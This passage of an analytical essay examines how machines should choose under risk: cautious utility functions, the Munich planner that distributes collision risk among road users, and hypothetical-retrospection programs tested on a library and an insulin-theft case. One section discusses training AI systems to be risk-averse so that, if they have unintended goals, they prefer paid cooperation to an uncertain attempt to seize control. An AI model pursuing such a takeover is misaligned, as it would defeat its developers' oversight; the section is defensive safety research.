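An error in the estimate has a similar effect. Suppose the 50% figure is the average of two possible true success rates, 30% and 70%, that the designer considers equally likely. Over a hundred cases, the probability that going right saves fewer people than going left is then about 39% instead of 0.04%, and it approaches 50% as the number of cases grows. The expected number of lives saved is still 150, so a risk-neutral designer has no reason to change the instruction. But Thoma's argument was meant to persuade cautious people too, and it relied on the risky policy being virtually certain to do better, which is not true in this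 case.

If the cases occur one after another, the designer can watch the results. Suppose only five of the first twenty right swerves succeed. That result is about 4,800 times as likely if the true success rate is 30% as if it is 70%, so the fleet should switch to swerving left. But watching the results doesn't help with a fault that strikes every vehicle on the same morning.

### Caution about resources

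Some recent work recommends risk-averse machines for a different reason. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power, as a safeguard in case they turn out to have goals that their developers didn't intend. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to an uncertain attempt to seize control. Forethought recommends the utility function

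$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth and $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 per dollar, the system prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

It isn't yet clear how well training can instil this caution. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied whether trained caution carries over to new situations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, and Forethought reports that caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on a written description of a cautious character. Those models did about as well as models trained directly on the test's format, and two of the four were better at carrying their caution over to unfamiliar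 choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that, without such training, newer models are mostly moving toward risk neutrality, with Claude Opus 5 an exception.

Forethought's function avoids some of the problems with the square root and with squared weights. It is a form of expected utility, so it doesn't make a machine abandon its plans, and its choices don't depend on past winnings or unrelated risks. Repeating a gamble doesn't change them either. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1963 that someone who would refuse a gamble at every level of wealth should also refuse a series of such gambles.

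If $w$ were lives saved, that consistency would mean saving fewer people on average. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per life, the bus narrowly prefers left in a single case and would do so in all hundred. It would value always swerving right no more highly than saving 98 people for certain, even though always swerving right saves 150 on average and almost never fewer than 100. Forethought warns against combining this function with the sole aim of maximising welfare, because the machine might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raised the risk of a terrible outcome.

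A machine's caution about its own money need not have this effect. Hedge funds design traders' pay so that even those who are careful with their own wealth are encouraged to take risks with the fund's, and Forethought suggests paying AI systems on the same principle. A machine paid this way could be cautious about its own resources and still swerve right.

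## A self-driving car that distributes risk among road users

Few self-driving cars will face a choice like the bus's, but all of them shift small risks from one person to another as they drive. When a car passes between a truck and a cyclist, moving toward the cyclist increases her risk, and moving toward the truck increases the risk to the car's passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, use this example to argue that designers should ask how a car ought to distribute risk, instead of whose life it ought to sacrifice.

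Manufacturers have a reason to distribute risk in favour of their own passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2014 patent in which Google described how a car might position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk, and a 2016 report that Mercedes-Benz would put the safety of its self-driving cars' occupants before that of pedestrians. They also cite a survey in which most people thought cars that minimised total harm were the most moral, but tended to prefer riding in one that would protect them no matter what.

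Three of these researchers, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, then built a planner that distributes risk by an explicit formula. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes the planner, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper's final version in February 2023. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives more detail and further tests.

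### From a path to a risk

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, varying in speed and sideways position. A neural network predicts each other road user's position at every moment as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely point. The probability of a collision is the share of that distribution that the car's outline would cover.

The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. If road users A and B collide, A's velocity changes by

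$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which the law of cosines gives from their two speeds and the angle between their directions of travel. The lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a 90 kg cyclist at 35 km/h above her own speed, her velocity changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. If a 15,000 kg truck runs into the car in the same way, the car's velocity changes by about 32 km/h.

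The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. $H$ is the probability that a crash causes an injury of at least grade three on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries by severity. Multiplying $H$ by the probability of a collision gives the planner's measure of risk, which is a road user's probability of suffering an injury that serious.

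In terms of expected utility, any such injury has a utility of −1 and everything else has a utility of 0. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't want the planner to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but counting them equally is itself a judgment that one is as bad as the other.

The risk of hitting a given cyclist varies along a path. The planner uses the highest value, because adding up the values would count one possible crash many times. It also assigns one risk to each road user rather than to each person, because a car can't know how many people are in another vehicle, as Geisslinger and colleagues noted in 2021. A bus with forty passengers therefore counts no more than a car with one.

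### Three people and two paths

To compare paths, the planner gives each one a cost for the way it distributes risk:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M$$

$J_B$ is the average risk. Minimising it for a given group of road users is the same as maximising expected utility, and Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. $J_E$, for equality, is the average difference between two road users' risks. Like Diamond's coin toss, it favours equal chances. $J_M$, for maximin, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on the path, however improbable, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts. The full cost also includes comfort and travel time.

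Suppose Ann is cycling along a road, Ben is in the self-driving car behind her, and Cal is driving toward them in the other lane. The car can pass close to Ann (path 1) or move further out toward Cal (path 2).

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's risk | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Ben's risk | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.625% × 0.8 = 0.005 |
| Cal's risk | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.625% × 0.8 = 0.005 |
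| Total risk | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Average difference | 0.006 | 0 |
| Highest risk | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Greatest harm | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Minimizing total risk leads to path 1, while equalizing risk leads to path 2. Maximin could lead to either. If it means protecting the person with the highest risk, the car takes path 2, because that halves Ann's risk. But the planner's version considers only the worst possible injury, which would come from a head-on crash with Cal, so the car takes path 1.

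With only the first two terms, the car takes path 2 if the weight on equality is more than a sixth of the weight on the Bayes principle. When the third term, maximin, is added and all weights are equal, the choice depends on $\gamma$, the exponent on harm. If $\gamma$ is 1, maximin favors path 1 by 0.3, while the other two terms together favor path 2 by 0.005. A higher exponent shrinks the maximin term, but the car doesn't take path 2 until $\gamma$ is about 24.

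Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each leads to absurd choices on its own. In their 2021 examples, following equality alone would mean letting two people die for certain rather than exposing one of them to a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01. Following maximin alone would mean inflicting a harm of 0.99 on any number of people rather than exposing one person to a 1% chance of a harm of 1.

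The 2021 paper also applies the formula to the trolley problem, in which the car must kill either one person or five. If the Bayes principle has any weight, the car kills the one. According to the paper, the other two principles favor neither choice, because the worst harm is 1 and five pairs of people have unequal risks in either case. But this count leaves out the car's passengers, who are safe. If they count as one more road user with no risk, six pairs are unequal when one person dies and ten when five do, so the equality principle also favors killing the one. The principle doesn't seem a very reliable measure of fairness if including someone who is safe can change its result.

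### A ceiling on risk and a discount for blame

Before comparing paths, the planner sets aside any path on which someone's risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. A maximum of 0.008 would rule out path 1 because of Ann's risk, and the car would take path 2 whatever the weights. A maximum of 0.003 would rule out both paths. The car would still have to choose one of them, but it would ignore comfort and travel time until it found an acceptable path. The planner counts risks below the maximum in full, unlike proposals to ignore negligible risks.

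Geisslinger and colleagues don't set a specific risk ceiling because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. In one of their simulations, a car without a ceiling overtakes a slow scooter on a country road despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a ceiling of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, although nobody programmed a rule about overtaking.

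The planner can also discount the risk to someone who created the danger, for example by running a red light. Each road user has a responsibility $r$, which is at least 0 and below 1, and the Bayes term is meant to count only $1-r$ of that person's risk. If Ann ran the light and her $r$ is 0.5, the average risk falls to 0.0023 on path 1 and 0.0042 on path 2. If only the first two terms are used, the weight on equality has to be about 31% of the Bayes weight, instead of 17%, to keep the car on path 2.

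The formula in the 2022 version divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With three road users, Ann's risk would be multiplied by 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative, so the Bayes term would favor increasing her risk. Geisslinger's dissertation divides both, so her risk is multiplied by a positive 1/6.

Deciding who is responsible is harder than correcting the formula. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car usually can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is being careless or fleeing from an attacker.

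### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of test problems for motion planning, with equal weights and without the discount for responsibility. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner exposed other road users to much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The planners differed less in the harm from simulated accidents, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes the settings for all three planners.

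Geisslinger later reran the scenarios with weights of 0.53 for the Bayes principle, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, and tested each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all accidents, on the scale where 1 is the greatest harm one road user can suffer.

| Planner | Self-driving car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
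| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Minimising total risk, which is plain expected-utility calculation, caused the least harm overall. Adding the other two principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by a further 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Neither difference means much, because a single crash can cause more harm than either amount.

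Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, and it harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. This may be because the rule ignores probability, so a car following it will accept a much more likely crash to avoid one that is slightly more severe but very improbable. Equality alone was best for pedestrians and cyclists, but it raised the harm to the self-driving car by more than half compared with the Bayes principle.

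Total harm was similar under the selfish and combined planners, but it was distributed differently. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 1.91 lower under the combined planner than under the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the self-driving car, but harm to the car rose by only 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles, who had no say in how the car drove, rose by 1.07.

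None of these figures can be used to predict accidents on real roads. Some scenarios are deliberately dangerous, and Geisslinger notes that the winning programs in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad problems solved only 36% to 50% of them. The other vehicles also follow fixed routes and never brake for the self-driving car, so they may hit it from behind where a real driver would slow down. This means the scenarios can't be used to test whether the discount for responsibility makes people more careful.

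The fixed traffic also complicates the results for the ceiling. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) reports that lower ceilings can reduce risk in the 2,000 scenarios. In Geisslinger's dissertation, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 lowered the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a ceiling of 1 in a million raised it to 12.73. He suggests that a more cautious car can cause accidents when other road users don't react to it. The Technical University of Munich said it had validated the algorithm only in simulations and planned to test it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

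### Whose weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open in 2022 because different countries, cultures or individuals might want different ones. To find a set of weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions, each about two options for two people. He used John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, in which people choose fairly because they don't know their own place in the situation. Respondents therefore judged each case as outsiders, and the questions didn't mention traffic.

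In one example, option A gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. Total risk is 0.48 under both options, so the Bayes principle ranks them equally. The equality principle favors B, and maximin favors A.

Geisslinger left out anyone who answered a question in under two seconds, which reduced the sample from 273 people to 247. The weights that best fitted their answers averaged 53.5% for the Bayes principle, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of respondents, some set of weights reproduced all nine answers, compared with the roughly 7% that would be expected if people answered at random. But individual weights varied widely, and the sample was mostly young men and heavily German.

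It is also doubtful that these weights apply to driving. The example question uses probabilities from 20% to 80%, at which risk and harm are similar in size. Collision probabilities on the road are usually tiny, so the planner has to shrink the maximin term with $\gamma$, which the survey didn't measure. Giving maximin a weight of 35% on the road therefore doesn't reproduce the trade-off respondents accepted.

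In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany, who used an interactive graphic of various traffic situations to show how they wanted a self-driving car to drive. Participants' choices differed significantly from a strategy of merely avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the cars people approve of and the cars they want to ride in may differ less when the choice is about risks. Participants faced no real risk in the survey, however, so their answers are only weak evidence of what people would buy.

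*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), which cites the Munich planner, proposes another way to bring in human judgment besides weights. It would evaluate a car's paths by how well they align with human reasons.

### Wrong probabilities and cheap targets

In the example with Ann, path 1 has the lower total only if her chance of a collision on it is below 2.6%. The estimate was 2%, so a fairly small error could change which path has the lower total. If the network underestimated every collision probability by the same factor, the Bayes and equality principles would still rank the paths in the same order, but some risks might exceed the ceiling undetected. An error that affects only cyclists can change the order. If Ann's true chances were more than 1.6 times the estimates on both paths, path 2 would have the lower total. A fleet with the same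 software would make the same mistake with every cyclist it passed.

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) aims to improve both the planner's risk model and its predictions. Better predictions would still leave other sources of error listed in the 2021 paper, such as noisy sensors, misidentified objects and hidden areas. The 2022 planner includes only uncertainty about where other road users will go, so its calculation leaves out a child hidden behind a parked van.

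The harm estimates can be wrong too. In the American crash records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected for this by treating both sides alike.

Even accurate estimates of harm may lead a car to shift risk toward well-protected people, because hitting them does less harm. Suppose a car is passing between two cyclists, one of whom wears a helmet that lowers the harm of a collision from 0.5 to 0.3. If the car stays in the middle, each cyclist has a 1% chance of a collision, and the total risk is 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.008. If it moves toward the cyclist with the helmet, her chance rises to 1.8% and the other's falls to 0.4%, for a total of 0.0054 + 0.002 = 0.0074. Under the Bayes principle, the car therefore moves toward her. If she had not worn the helmet, the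 car would have stayed in the middle, so wearing it raises her risk from 0.005 to 0.0054.

The equality principle counteracts this effect, and with the survey's weights it is barely strong enough to keep the car in the middle. It is no longer strong enough if the comparison also includes the car's passengers and they face no risk, as in the trolley problem.

The Munich planner avoids this problem because it has so little information about people's protection. According to the 2021 paper, a car can't get information about another vehicle's seat belts and airbags. The harm model distinguishes only between people inside and outside vehicles. But a camera can detect a helmet, so a lack of information won't always protect the people who wear one. A designer could instead calculate harm as if everyone had the same equipment. The planner does account for the protection of a car's body, which shifts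 risk from cyclists to people in vehicles. This is easier to defend, since a car, unlike a helmet, endangers other people.

### What the official rules allow

The German ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. As Geisslinger and colleagues explain, the commission ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others and making decisions based on age. But it accepted minimising the number of victims if the decision is based on forecast probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It also required self-driving cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers.

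The case for the planner depends on the difference between distributing risk and sacrificing someone, but its formula doesn't contain that difference. If Ann's chance of a collision rises from 2% to 100%, the cost function still adds up the same terms. The ceiling helps only if there is another acceptable path. In the trolley problem there is none, so the car kills one person to save five, which the commission would forbid if that person was not already in danger. Even at 2%, the only uncertainty is whether the crash with Ann will happen, so a strict reader of the rule could say that her identity is already established.

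The European Commission's expert group supported the planner's approach more directly in 2020. According to Geisslinger's dissertation, its 20 recommendations include reducing inequalities in vulnerability among road users, managing dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk, and giving users a choice. The planner's weights could offer that choice by letting users set how much risk to accept on behalf of others.

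The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles forbids them from prioritising the protection of people inside over that of people outside. This rules out the selfish planner but doesn't set how much extra risk passengers should bear. In Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk to the self-driving car was about 50% higher under the combined planner than under the selfish one.

Enforcing the rule would also be difficult. Geisslinger found that the paths of the selfish and combined planners look almost the same in any one scenario, so an inspector would have to compare many paths to discover that a car passes slightly too close to cyclists. The EU had already banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they make collisions more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. That ban is easier to enforce because an inspector can see a bull bar.

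## A library system and a theft of insulin: judging a choice from each outcome

A cyclist injured by a self-driving car may ask why it passed so close to her, and the total of a cost function is a poor answer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure that prepares for such questions, called hypothetical retrospection. The chooser imagines each possible outcome of an action, looks back from it, and asks whether the decision was defensible given the information available beforehand. The aim is to find an action that the chooser could defend from every outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into a program for single choices, and in 2025 Kolker and colleagues extended it to plans with several steps.

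Hansson's own example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses and loses gets nothing, but can say they had an even chance of something far better than an apple. Someone who takes the apple has no such defense for passing up that chance, so the procedure recommends the toss. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they couldn't have foreseen, whereas he is looking for flaws in the reasoning behind a decision.

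### When one outcome defeats another

Hansson didn't give steps for comparing the outcomes of different actions, so Kolker and colleagues added a rule. In their program, every possible outcome supplies an argument that its action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats that argument if two conditions hold:

1. The other action did better in its own outcome.
2. The other action also had the better prospects beforehand.

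For a utilitarian theory, "better" means a higher utility in the first condition and a higher expected utility in the second. For a moral rule, the first condition is that this outcome breaks the rule and the other doesn't, and the second is that this action was more likely to break it. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the defeated outcomes. The 2025 paper calls this sum the action's non-acceptability, and the program chooses the action with the lowest sum.

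Jill's choice of drug A passes the test. If B turns out to be the cure, prescribing it would have given John a utility of 100 instead of 80. But B's expected utility was only 50, so nobody can fault Jill for prescribing A. If she prescribes B and John dies, she can be faulted, because A would have done better and she could have expected it to.

### The library

Kolker and colleagues tested their program on an automated university library. A student logs on the night before a test to look for something to revise from. The other students started revising a month ago, and the library system's records show that they all borrowed the same book. The system can recommend that book or not use this information.

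If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. Recommending it therefore raises the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. But there is also a 5% chance that the other students find out how the system used their data. Suppose passing has a utility of 1, and the others finding out has a utility of either −1 or −5.

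| Outcome | Probability | Utility if discovery costs 1 | Utility if discovery costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend: pass, no discovery | 0.513 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommend: pass, discovery | 0.027 | 0 | −4 |
| Recommend: fail, no discovery | 0.437 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend: fail, discovery | 0.023 | −1 | −5 |
| Ignore: pass | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore: fail | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of recommending | | 0.49 | 0.29 |
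| Expected utility of ignoring | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a cost of 1, recommending the book has a higher expected utility than ignoring it, so nothing can defeat any of its outcomes. If the system ignores the book and the student fails, that choice can't be defended, because recommending the book had the higher expected utility and could have led to a pass. The system recommends the book because recommending has the lower score, 0 compared with 0.7 for ignoring it.

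When discovery lowers utility by 5, ignoring has the higher expected utility, by 0.01. Ignoring now defeats every outcome of recommending except a pass that nobody finds out about. Recommending scores 0.487 and ignoring 0, so the system does not recommend. The two actions have equal expected utility when discovery lowers utility by 4.8.

Near that point, the program's scores misleadingly make a close decision look decisive. If the disutility of discovery is 4.7, recommending scores 0 and ignoring scores 0.7. If it is 4.9, recommending scores 0.487 and ignoring scores 0. In each case, the expected utilities differ by only 0.005. A designer would have to look at the expected utilities to see how close the decision was.

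The program chooses the same action as expected-utility calculation in both versions, and it always will when it uses one utilitarian theory with one scale. Nothing can defeat the action with the highest expected utility, because no other action had better prospects. Every other action has at least one outcome no better than its own average, and the best action has at least one outcome no worse than its higher average, so the best action defeats each of the others in at least one outcome. The best action therefore scores 0 and the rest score more. The procedure can change a decision only if the designer adds something to the single scale, such as a ranking of goods or a moral rule.

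### Putting one good above another

Hansson objects to measuring all goods on a single scale because some don't seem proportional to each other. A holiday is worth more than an apple, but it is hard to say how much more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 doesn't settle the comparison. Kolker and colleagues therefore let the designer sort utilities into classes with lexical priority, so a lower class counts only when the higher ones are tied.

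In the library, the designer no longer has to decide whether the disutility of discovery exceeds 4.8. If avoiding discovery is in the higher class, the system ignores the book, even if the book guarantees a pass and the chance of discovery is one in a million. If passing is in the higher class, the system recommends the book, even if discovery is certain and the book raises the chance of passing by only 0.1 percentage points. A ranking is easier to choose than a number, but a mistake in the ranking has much larger effects.

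Also, the lower class can decide the choice only when the actions have exactly the same prospects in the higher class, which will hardly ever happen with estimated probabilities. If a designer ranks discovery above passing, whether students pass will almost never affect the system's choice.

Kolker and colleagues admit that their program puts higher classes first "no matter how remote their probabilities". They imagine replacing the single apple with a free apple every day and making the holiday extremely unlikely. Giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a slim chance of a holiday is much harder to justify than giving up one apple for an even chance, but the program treats the two choices alike. This resembles fanaticism, except that the improbable good doesn't have to be enormous if the designer has put it in the top class. Kolker and colleagues conclude that expected utility still has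 a part to play, but they don't say how to combine it with the classes. Their program also can't represent uncertainty about the utilities themselves.

### A ban on using students' data

A designer might instead forbid the system from using students' records for this purpose. Kolker and colleagues mention two grounds for such a rule: British data protection law, which limits the use of personal data to specified purposes, and the doctrine of double effect, which forbids producing a good effect by means of a bad one.

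Suppose the designer adds this ban to the simplest utilitarian theory, which considers only whether the student passes. Recommending the book always breaks the ban and ignoring it never does, so the ban counts against every outcome of recommending, which scores 1. The utilitarian theory still counts against ignoring the book if the student then fails, so ignoring scores 0.7. The system ignores the book because that choice has the lower score.

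The ban prevailed because recommending the book was certain to break it, while ignoring the book had only a 70% chance of leading to a failure. The designer had not ranked the ban above the student's success. The program would give the same scores if the student's life depended on the book instead of a test, because when two theories have equal rank, it considers how probable a defeated outcome is but not how serious it is. Hansson's own rule for moral dilemmas does consider seriousness, because it compares how badly each action violates moral requirements from the viewpoint that is worst for that action.

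Moral rules are harder to apply when it is uncertain whether an action will break them. Hansson shows that forbidding every action with some chance of a violation would be far too restrictive. Philosophers often suggest forbidding an action only if the probability of a violation is above some threshold. Kolker and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the threshold should be.

Repetition makes any fixed limit hard to defend. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the library makes a hundred independent recommendations, each with a 0.9% chance of exposing someone's data. Each recommendation is permissible on its own, but the chance of at least one exposure is about 60%, so the rule would forbid all hundred if the designer judged them as one policy.

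Kolker and colleagues warn that allowing a higher risk when the benefit is greater could turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. This happens in the simplest case, where the limit on the probability $p$ rises in proportion to the benefit $b$. The rule then permits an action if $p\le b/k$, which is the same as requiring $b-kp\ge 0$. This is an expected-utility test in which a violation has a disutility of $k$. In the library, $b$ is 0.24 and $p$ is 0.05, so the rule permits recommending the book if $k$ is at most 4.8.

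The program doesn't need a threshold, because it only compares how likely each action was to break the rule. If the ban covered discovery instead of the use of data, it would defeat only the 5% of outcomes in which the others find out. Recommending would then score 0.05 and ignoring 0.7, so the system would recommend the book. This is a sensible way to treat a small risk, but it makes the rule much less absolute, because each percentage point of risk adds 0.01 to a total that other considerations can outweigh.

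### Hal, Carla and two hours of waiting

The library system makes one choice, but many machines have to plan a series of choices. Kolker and colleagues criticise most existing ethical machines for taking whichever action looks best immediately. Their 2025 planner compares policies in hindsight from each outcome, where an outcome is a whole history, meaning the sequence of states and actions up to some time limit.

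The example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbor Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of living until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Each death has a utility of −10.

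| Policy | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two hours | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 |
| Steal now | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Wait one hour, then steal if alive | 0.70 | 0.10 | −8 |

Stealing at once has the highest expected utility, although it raises Carla's risk of death from 0 to 0.25. A machine that calculated only one hour ahead would also steal, because it would score waiting at −6. But if stealing scored −7, that machine would wait, because it would leave out the danger of the second hour, which lowers the score for waiting to −8.4.

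Now suppose the planner also has a rule against stealing, with the same rank as the utilitarian theory. The rule defeats every outcome of stealing, for a score of 1. The utilitarian theory defeats waiting whenever Hal dies, for a score of 0.84, so the planner tells Hal to wait. (The paper's general formula counts every attack on an outcome separately. That would give stealing a score of 3, because waiting has three possible histories, but the worked example counts each theory only once.)

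As in the library, breaking the rule can't score better than following it on these terms. If the delivery were ten hours away, Hal would have about one chance in 10,000 of surviving the wait, but waiting would score 0.9999 and the planner would still choose it. Stealing could at best tie with waiting, and only if waiting were certain to kill him.

Ranking the theories gives clearer answers. The planner ignores a theory's objection to a policy if a higher-ranked theory prefers that policy to the alternative that prompted the objection. If utility ranks first, stealing scores 0 and waiting scores 0.84, so Hal steals. If the rule ranks first, waiting scores 0 and stealing scores 1, so he waits, however likely he is to die.

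### The larger experiment

Kolker and colleagues then ran their planner on a version with 286 combinations of state and time. The delivery is 200 minutes away, divided into twenty ten-minute steps, and Hal now has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house he has a 20% chance of being arrested and forced to wait. If he takes her insulin, she has a 10% chance of dying in each step until the delivery. He can also leave her money. Hal's well-being and Carla's count as separate theories, which the designer can rank.

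| Ranking | Policy chosen | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the no-stealing rule equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| With a rule that allows theft if Hal compensates Carla | Steal and leave the larger sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

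If Hal's death still counts as −10, smaller losses could account for the rest of his −10.21, because utilities add up along a history. Kolker and colleagues don't say what these losses are. The planner's starting estimates deduct 0.4 when Hal waits and 0.1 when Carla loses her insulin, and traces of these deductions may remain in the totals. The extra loss doesn't seem to affect the comparison. Hal's two figures differ by 1.28, which at 10 per death means that stealing improves his chance of living by 12.8 percentage points.

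The same 12.8% follows from the setup if Hal has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla then has a 15% chance of surviving eighteen steps without insulin. The chance that Hal steals the insulin and Carla dies is therefore 0.128 × 0.85 = 0.109, which is the non-acceptability in the first row. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score is above 0 because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. On their own rule this can't be the reason, because stealing gives Hal his best prospects, so the objection arises under Carla's theory rather than his.

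They also write that stealing matches intuition, because Hal's life is at greater risk. On these numbers, the case for stealing is very weak, since waiting means about 1 expected death and stealing means 0.872 + 0.109 = 0.981. Once Hal has the insulin in his hand, taking it saves him and gives Carla an 85% chance of dying. Many people who would excuse the theft in the two-hour version would probably condemn it here.

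The no-stealing rule raises theft's score by 0.128, from 0.109 to 0.237, because it counts against only the histories in which Hal lives long enough to steal. Waiting would score nearly 1, since Hal would almost certainly die, so the planner still chooses theft, even though stealing raises his chance of living only from almost nothing to 12.8%. Yet in the two-hour version, with the rule at equal rank, the planner chose waiting, although stealing would have raised his chance from 16% to 75%. The rule has less force here only because Hal will probably die before he can break it, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for that difference.

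Compensation works in a similar way. The larger sum has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, so theft without adequate payment has a probability of 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038. Adding this to the 0.109 gives a total of 0.147. (The published table ranks Carla below Hal in this run, but that ranking should have removed the 0.109, so the two were probably equal.) Without a theory that requires compensation, the amount of money Hal leaves does not affect how the planner ranks its options.

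In another test, the planner had to give Hal some chance of getting insulin within a limited time budget, which ruled out waiting at home. Given only two theories, Carla's well-being and the no-stealing rule, it chose to steal, with a score of 0. The rule had no effect because none of the remaining policies avoided theft altogether. Hansson would expect something like this, since he thinks we always choose an action over its alternatives and should judge it by comparing it with them. But this means a score of 0 doesn't show that an action is harmless, and a designer can lower the score for theft by removing the honest option.

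### What the arguments add, and their cost

Kolker and colleagues argue that the procedure makes a machine easier to question because it resembles an ordinary dispute. Someone complains that another action would not have broken a principle, and the machine replies that the other action was more likely to break a different one. The affected person gets an answer about the outcome that actually happened to them, and an inspector could reproduce that answer. If the library system ignored the book and the student failed, the student could ask why, and the system could cite the ban on using other people's data.

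The explanation is less useful with only a utilitarian theory. Every complaint gets the same answer, that the chosen action had the higher expected utility, which an ordinary expected-utility machine could also provide. In the version where discovery lowers utility by 5, the student who failed would learn that recommending the book scored 0.29 and ignoring it scored 0.30.

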